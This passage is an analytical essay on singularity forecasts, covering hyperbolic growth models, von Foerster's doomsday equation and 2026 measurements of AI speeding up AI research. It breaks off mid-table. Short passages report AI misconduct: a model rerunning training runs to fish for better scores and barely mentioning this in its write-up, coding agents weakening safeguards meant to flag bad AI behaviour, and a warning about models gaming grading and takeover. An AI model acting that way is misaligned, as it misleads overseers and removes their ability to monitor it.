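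People who set limits on machines also have a poor record. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suspected that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue did so, though it could only play chess. Bringsjord's comparison with a sharp toddler held up for about a decade. If we judge the next claim about what computers can't do by this record, we have to doubt it for the same reason that critics doubt the next date for the Singularity.

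## Growth curves and formal models of a break

Some forecasters use an equation to predict when a radical break will come. They measure past growth in something such as world population or software efficiency, and extend the curve until something dramatic happens. The curve reaches a mathematical singularity only if the growth is hyperbolic rather than exponential.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

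A quantity x grows exponentially when its growth rate k stays the same however large x gets, so that dx/dt = kx. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way. At 1 per cent a year, they double about every 70 years but remain finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size:

dx/dt = k x^(1+a), with a greater than 0

Dividing both sides by x^(1+a) and integrating gives x^(-a) = x0^(-a) − ak(t − t0), where x0 is the size at the starting date t0. The right-hand side falls steadily, and x becomes infinite when it reaches zero. That happens at

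t0 + 1/(a k x0^a)

Suppose x starts at 1, initially grows at 1 per cent a year, and a is 1. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next twelve and a half, and all the doublings together take 100 years. Exponential growth from the same start would reach only 2.7 by then. After the first ten years, however, the hyperbolic quantity is 1.111 and the exponential one 1.105, so a forecaster with slightly inaccurate data couldn't tell which curve the data followed.

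The date also depends heavily on a. If a is 0.1 instead of 1, the formula reaches infinity in 1,000 years. If a is negative, growth slows as the quantity gets bigger. Since no real population or economy can be infinite, a hyperbolic formula must stop being accurate before its singularity.

Kurzweil's curves are exponential, so they have no singularity of this kind. He also argues that the growth rate of computing is rising, but his curve still has a finite value at every date. His 2045 is the year when he expects machines to pass a threshold he chose, a billion times human intelligence. If machine intelligence doubles every year, a threshold of a million would give about 2035 and a threshold of a trillion about 2055. The curve doesn't determine which threshold to use, though he may have good reasons for choosing a billion.

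### The population of the world in 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist and leading figure in cybernetics, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, his colleagues at the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assumed that animals compete more as their numbers rise, so a population's growth slows and eventually stops. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought people might differ because they can communicate. They pictured humanity as a coalition playing a game against nature, where adding members can make the coalition more effective. The growth rate would then rise with the population.

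They fitted this idea to 24 published estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. The value of a came out at about 1.01, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population. Their formula for the population in year t is

179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 per cent. At the start of 2000, 26.87 years remained, which is 26.0 when raised to the power 0.99. Dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a population of 6.88 billion. The table compares this and three other results with real figures. The 1960 figure is the World Bank's, from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and the others are from makemechart's *World Population Growth*, which takes its numbers from Wikipedia.

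| Start of year | Formula, billions | Real population, billions | Formula compared with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 8 per cent too low |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.32 | 5 per cent too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.14 | 12 per cent too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.84 | 3.4 times too high |

For thirty years, the population grew slightly faster than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern puts the turning point at around 1993 in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). Harold Dorn, a public health expert, was right in 1962 that the forecast would fail, but he expected it to fail much sooner than it did. He predicted that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate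 its unreliability", according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

The formula's failure showed in growth rates before it showed in population totals. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to about 1.7 per cent in the late 1960s. The real rate peaked at 2.09 per cent around then, according to Worldometer's *World Population*. In the 1980s the formula implied about 2.4 per cent a year, while the real rate was about 1.8. The totals still fit the formula very well, because the population had moved ahead of it and took years to lose that lead. By 2025 the formula implied more than 50 per cent a year, and the real rate was 0.85.

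### Why the fit failed, and what the authors meant

Population had grown hyperbolically because more people produced better technology, which kept more people alive to have children. This loop broke when people who could expect their children to survive had fewer of them. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the population at about 8.3 billion and reports that demographers in dozens of countries worry about too few births.

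Cohen's remark is fair to the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends with a few paragraphs on lowering the birth rate. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that the average family would need to have just over two children. Average family size has since moved much closer to that number without any central mechanism.

Demographers pointed out at the time that the formula was also bound to fail for a biological reason. Its doubling time is about half the time left until doomsday, so from about May 2025 the population would have had to double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula fails for the distant past too. The authors calculated that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, and they enjoyed the absurdity.

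Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. The fit gave 2026.87, or mid-November, with an error of 5.5 years either way. He looked through this range for a Friday the thirteenth and found one in November 2026 that was also his birthday. The forecast fails even if we allow for the error. If we move doomsday to 2032, the end of the range, and keep the other constants, the formula still gives almost 15 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the real number.

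The intent of the rest of the paper is harder to establish. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, considers whether the paper was a warning, a satire of fears about population or a mathematical trick. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, never broke character in print and never wrote about population again. His archive shows that an early version had people "choke" to death, which the authors later changed to being "squeezed" to death. It also shows that he wrote an angry reply to a letter in *Science* and had to revise it at the last minute when he learned that the letter was a joke.

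The complexity researcher Luis Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that von Foerster wanted to show that models of an unchanging system are hopeless, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha was answering the economist Javier Birchenall, who had just called the equation's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. I think both are right. Rocha's account of the joke is believable because he heard it from von Foerster. But Birchenall's warning is still needed, since a reader who took the formula literally in 1975 would have had fifteen years of good results to support her.

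### Does the economy grow hyperbolically?

Economists have built similar models of technology and output. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed that a larger population produces more inventions, because anyone may think of one and everyone can then use it. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive. The population's growth rate was therefore roughly proportional to its size, as von Foerster and his colleagues had found.

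Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. His model implies that technology should have advanced fastest where the most people lived. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, as he expected. That is a striking success for such a simple model, but there are very few of these regions, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

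Robin Hanson fitted the same long history with a series of exponential curves. In his account, the human economy doubled very roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 280 times faster in the first transition and about 60 times faster in the second. A third transition of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's curves have no singularity, and they don't show when the next transition will come, since two earlier ones are hardly enough to establish a pattern.

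In 2020 David Roodman published a hyperbolic growth model with random variation, in which a good or bad century affects all later ones. When he fitted it to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years, the median date for infinite output was 2047. He didn't expect output to become infinite, and he noted that recent growth had been slower than the model predicted. The closeness of 2047 to Kurzweil's date is a coincidence, because Kurzweil could have arrived at 2035 by choosing a lower threshold.

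William Nordhaus tested whether the economy was already heading for a singularity. In his analysis, the answer depends on whether computers can replace other things we spend money on. If they can, then as they become cheaper, capital should take a rising share of income and productivity should grow faster. If they can't, people will spend a shrinking share of their income on computing, and industries with slow productivity growth will hold back overall growth. For example, faster computers don't let an orchestra play a symphony in half the time.

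In a 2021 article Nordhaus reported seven tests of this kind. Five were evidence against an approaching singularity, and two were evidence for one, but the trends in those two were so slow that they would take about a century to produce it. The results are good evidence that an economic singularity was not under way before about 2020. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because his data come from before companies used language models on a large scale.

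Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the slowdown in population growth "cancelled" the singularity, because growing wealth no longer leads to more people and therefore to more inventors. He suggests that AI might restore this link by turning money into researchers. A company can't double its supply of human experts in a year, but it can buy twice as many computers, or write software that does twice as much with the computers it has.

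### When AI does the research

Recent models concentrate on the second possibility, in which better software alone speeds up AI research. The standard version appears in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort:

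dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The number λ measures how much research output increases when more researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. The right-hand side then becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which gives the hyperbolic equation again, with a = λ − β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

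Researchers usually express the returns to software research as the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of research yields more than enough extra effort for the next round. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how large each improvement would be, and researchers use r to try to measure this.

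If there is no penalty for parallel work, λ is 1 and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the current time for software improvements to double the efficiency of training. Starting from there, we can work out how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
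|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 4 months |

The difference between 0.7 and 1.2 is thus enormous in its effects. Unfortunately it is also well within the uncertainty of most estimates.

### The dispute over r

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, compares the main estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He lists results from Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill beside his own, and also cites Eth and Davidson, who give only a range of 1 to 4.

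| Estimate | What they measured | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

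Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Four of the five central values point to an explosion, but they aren't independent, because the researchers use similar models and some of the same data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, called the evidence for hyperbolic growth in software inconclusive and recommended preparing for it anyway. That still seems reasonable.

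Tadepalli estimates that efficiency on a fixed task has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or 1.33 doublings, while staff at leading AI companies have been growing by a factor of about 2.4, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07. The estimate closest to what he wants to measure would by itself give an r of about 1.36, but it relies on a small number of openly available models over a short period, so he pools it with three others to get the 2.5.

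Several biases affect all such estimates. Computing power grew rapidly while researchers were collecting the data. If some software improvements only help on very large computers, past progress owed part of its speed to hardware, and r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Counting people who publish papers, as Ho and Whitfill did, is also a rough way to measure research effort.

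Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would become ten times faster in about 17 months if there were no other bottlenecks. However, their average for λ is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. The more usual assumption is that researchers get in each other's way. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the timing depends on λ as well as r.

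### Bottlenecks and replies

AI systems that do research need computers to test their ideas as well as to think of them. A thousand chemists who share one microscope won't work a thousand times as fast as one chemist. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the outcome depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can, an explosion is possible when r is high enough. If it can't, progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion, and nothing in the history of software suggests that improvements have this effect.

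We can't yet tell from the data which case we are in. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion. More efficient software doesn't remove this bottleneck, because it also makes the largest models larger. Critics usually reply that researchers already learn a lot from small experiments and could get better at it. This is plausible, although small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at a very large scale.

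Some research tasks may also resist automation. Tadepalli's model treats these separately from efficiency, because the simpler model oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore requires both that AI systems come to need less computing power fast enough and that they take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves fast enough, people doing the last few tasks hold up the research, while fast automation alone leaves the same computing power spread over more and more tasks.

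He finds the second condition easier to meet, with a return of 3.45 where 1 is needed, partly because the tasks AI can complete have been getting longer quickly. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, mostly the one for efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

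Training data are another possible limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a test. AI research has many tests of this kind, while biology has fewer.

Time can also limit AI research, because training a leading model can take three months or more. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, after four doublings the next would have to take less than three months. This resembles the demographers' objection that pregnancy takes nine months, but it is weaker, because companies can improve a model after its main training and more efficient methods reach the same level with less training. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far these methods can go.

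Even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1, because computers can run only so fast and some problems can't be solved until others are. How far software can improve before then matters as much as r. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, allows for a maximum of from 50 times to 100 million times the efficiency of early 2025. With an r of 1.2, an improvement of 100 million times would make progress more than twenty times as fast by the end, which would deserve to be called an explosion, whereas a fiftyfold improvement would only about double its speed.

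Ben Recht, who teaches a seminar on the history of forecasting, argues in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that forecasts of AI doom repeat the mistake of the 1970s computer models that warned of overpopulation. He objects that charts and simulations make fear look objective. Fitting a curve to AI progress doesn't make the curve a law of nature. Von Foerster had 24 estimates covering nearly two thousand years, while the people estimating r have at most a few decades of data.

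Recht adds that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what AI companies are spending huge sums to build. This is a good reason to hold the companies responsible, but it weakens his comparison with population. The population loop broke because millions of couples wanted fewer children, whereas the companies want to close the AI loop. It would fail only if they hit one of the bottlenecks, ran out of money, or were stopped.

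### What the equations leave out

These models describe how fast the change would be, and with good data they might help estimate how near it is. They can't show that it would be irreversible, because the usual equations assume from the start that the level of technology never falls. But people sometimes lose technologies. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians made bone tools for thousands of years and then stopped. Software is much easier to copy than the skill of making a bone tool, so losing it is less likely, but governments could still shut down the computers that run it.

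Faster AI research does not make the change total either. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress very much if running experiments, obtaining special materials and meeting regulations take as long as before.

The equations also have no term for whether the result is good. Chan and colleagues think the same explosion could bring medical cures forward by decades, leave people unable to control the machines, or let one company or state escape every check on its power. The outcome may depend on which discoveries come first. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

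Von Foerster's archive contains a letter from a reader who had noticed this gap in his equation, in which wanted and unwanted children add equally to N. She was a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, and wrote to him in November 1960 after reading about Doomsday in *Time*. She was pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and told him about other women whom the law had forced to bear children they didn't want. If women could choose, she wrote, the population problem would soon take care of itself. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

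## What AI development in 2026 shows about a near break

Growth models depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators began publishing measurements of this speedup. Their results are mostly evidence about whether a break is near and whether it would be fast. There is much less evidence on whether it would be irreversible or total.

### Progress at twice the old pace

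The most detailed study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

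The main measure is an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The past year therefore brought roughly as much progress as two years at the old pace, provided that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Other analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The newest models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the tests, which makes further progress harder to detect.

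Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration that seemed to begin in 2024, when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR was confident that the latest acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times what it was before.

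Readers can't check the guess, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster, which is plausible. METR took no payment and could state its main conclusions freely, so those conclusions deserve some trust. But METR admitted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

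Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report from August. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company stated that it had met this threshold. It based that statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

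### What a doubling would require

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for the overall pace of research to double. She works at METR but took no part in the study.

AI models improve through more computing power and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software research must go about three times as fast.

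Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, research output rises only with the square root of labour. Tripling the output then takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times the labour, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed.

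Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of such gains. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

A newer experiment avoids the problem by timing the work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models from the same company, but it comes from a pilot study with a single task. The experiment also didn't measure how fast people would have been without AI.

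Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on the parameter r in the growth models. One doubling of the pace can't settle that, because a single step up to a new steady pace would look the same so far. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

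The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though the scenario's own team had earlier found progress to be behind it.

### What agents can finish alone

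OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a narrower measure, the share of tasks that the company's agents complete without human help. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

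Coding agents' average success rates hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and they may have become better at choosing. If agents succeed at 23 of 100 tasks, and researchers learn not to assign 50 of the 77 that fail, the success rate doubles to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. The agents have almost certainly improved as well, but the figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

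OpenAI's agents now do an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, eleven times as much as before. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) sensibly treats this as a measure of activity, since an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. More interestingly, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

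Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to match a training method from a recent paper they had never seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to think of an idea, program it, test it and decide what to try next.

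Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method was much slower to train, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its final write-up barely mentioned them.

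Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out a good idea. The comparison is rather hard on the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Many human researchers who try to beat a strong baseline also fail, and don't publish a paper about it. The test shows that these models couldn't match a good piece of human research, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

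These failures are compatible with METR's doubling. A researcher can test her own ideas much faster when agents write the code and watch the experiments overnight. Good's loop requires AI to come up with the ideas too, because otherwise people would remain the slowest part of it. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

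### A sudden change in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of a sudden change in a whole field. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

AI has also solved problems that, unlike benchmark problems, had no known answers. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given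 size can differ from its expected value.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions that mathematicians then had to answer: whether the formal statement means the same as Riemann's, whether the code runs without errors, whether it proves that statement and no other, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean community answered them within a day and declared its "full confidence" in the proof.

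Understanding the proof will take longer. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. This is a small example of a prediction horizon, since mathematicians know that the theorem is true before anyone can say why. But they could check the result without following the reasoning, just as a spectator can tell which grandmaster won without understanding the moves.

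The proof also took months of expert guidance from Alpöge, so it isn't an example of a machine working alone. OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October comes closer, because most of them needed only a single prompt. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Mathematics was well suited to a sudden change because checking a formal proof is easy and reliable. A model can learn from millions of attempts, and people can accept the result without trusting the model. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. AI research lies in between. It has automatic tests, but each test uses expensive computers, and a model can exploit noise in the score, as Fable 5 did.

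The change was fast by the standards of the field, and it is irreversible, because a proved theorem stays proved. But it was far from total, since most people's lives went on as before.

### Jobs, growth and the expected lag

A radical break across the whole economy would show up in employment and growth, and so far it hasn't. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* puts American unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than one and a half million people in an ordinary month. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend.

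AI may be affecting young workers first. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In Canada, however, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain part of the decline there.

American output normally grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year, doubling in roughly 25 to 35 years. Robin Hanson's third transition would double the world economy within weeks or months, which would be obvious without statistical analysis.

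AI companies are growing far faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total is a simpler explanation for this acceleration than hyperbolic growth. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth sped up.

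New technology rarely affects the economy at once, so the absence of an economic break is not strong evidence against a near one. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but productivity in American factories didn't surge until the 1920s. Owners first had to replace the central steam engine, with its shafts and belts, and rearrange the building around separate motors. Computers took perhaps twenty years to have a comparable effect.

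AI should spread faster than earlier technologies did, because an office can start using a better model the day it comes out. If AI accounts for 0.2 per cent of an economy and its share grows fivefold each year, it will account for 5 per cent after two years. Economists could therefore see almost no effect at one election and a large one by the next. An intelligence explosion would also begin inside a few AI companies, with unreleased models. We should therefore expect ordinary unemployment figures in 2026 whether or not a break comes in 2028.

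This excuse should weaken if companies automate their research by the end of 2027, as some extrapolations suggest, and productivity still looks ordinary in the early 2030s. That would be good evidence that the change wasn't total.

### How much has changed, and could anyone go back?

The best models can't yet replace the staff of a small research organisation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two scored 65 per cent. A report that fails a third of its requirements still needs somebody to fix it, so this score doesn't mean that Epoch AI could dismiss two thirds of its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models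 tested in November, including the successors of the two top scorers, met the standard for an employee.

There is little direct evidence about irreversibility. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. People who depend on a tool this much won't readily give it up, and neither will their employers. But the question was hypothetical, and the law can still make a company go back, even if that is expensive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, evidently thinks there is still time to choose. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

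We can't tell from the measurements of speed, or from the growth equations, whether the result would be good. Evidence for cures would have to come from clinical trials. Evidence of loss of control includes an OpenAI report from October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. That is a reason to worry about what agents do when people aren't watching, but it is far less serious than human extinction.

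### What forecasters expect, and of what

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia. He argues that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. Fable 5's reruns are a modest example of such gaming, but they don't show that a model would try to take power or that it would succeed.

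The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, shortened his forecast the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. His analogy between mathematics and AI research is reasonable for the parts of the research that a computer can score with little compute, but less so for deciding which large, expensive experiment to run.

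Ege Erdil, who has worked on several of the growth estimates, is a leading sceptic of short timelines and has stressed the bottlenecks in experiments and data. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Yet he also gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts concern different events. AI could take over without being the best at everything, and it could outdo every AI researcher while people still did most other jobs. Almost everyone expects full automation to come last. Christiano, Patel and Erdil therefore disagree less than their dates suggest, though Patel is clearly more confident than Erdil about the next few years.

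In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. That date is now close. AI might already meet Amodei's Nobel Prize standard in mathematics, but it is hard to believe that a model meets it in most disciplines when it can't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

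Precise definitions of a speedup help only if forecasters read them. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked participants how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. It measured progress in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) and defined tripling as two years with as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Some participants still seemed to have a different event in mind. METR's doubling doesn't simply amount to two thirds of this tripling, because it uses a different measure and a later baseline period.

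The Forecasting Research Institute last surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, before METR's study and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the panel's next answers will be more informative.

### Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

The thresholds in the table are rough judgements for the period up to about 2030. A slowdown counts against a break only if it comes from technical limits. If governments ordered the slowdown, we wouldn't learn how fast AI could have improved.

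| What to observe | Favours a radical break | Favours steady fast progress | Favours a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace on METR's measure, compared with 2024–25 | Passes four times and keeps rising | Stays at about twice | Falls back towards the old pace |
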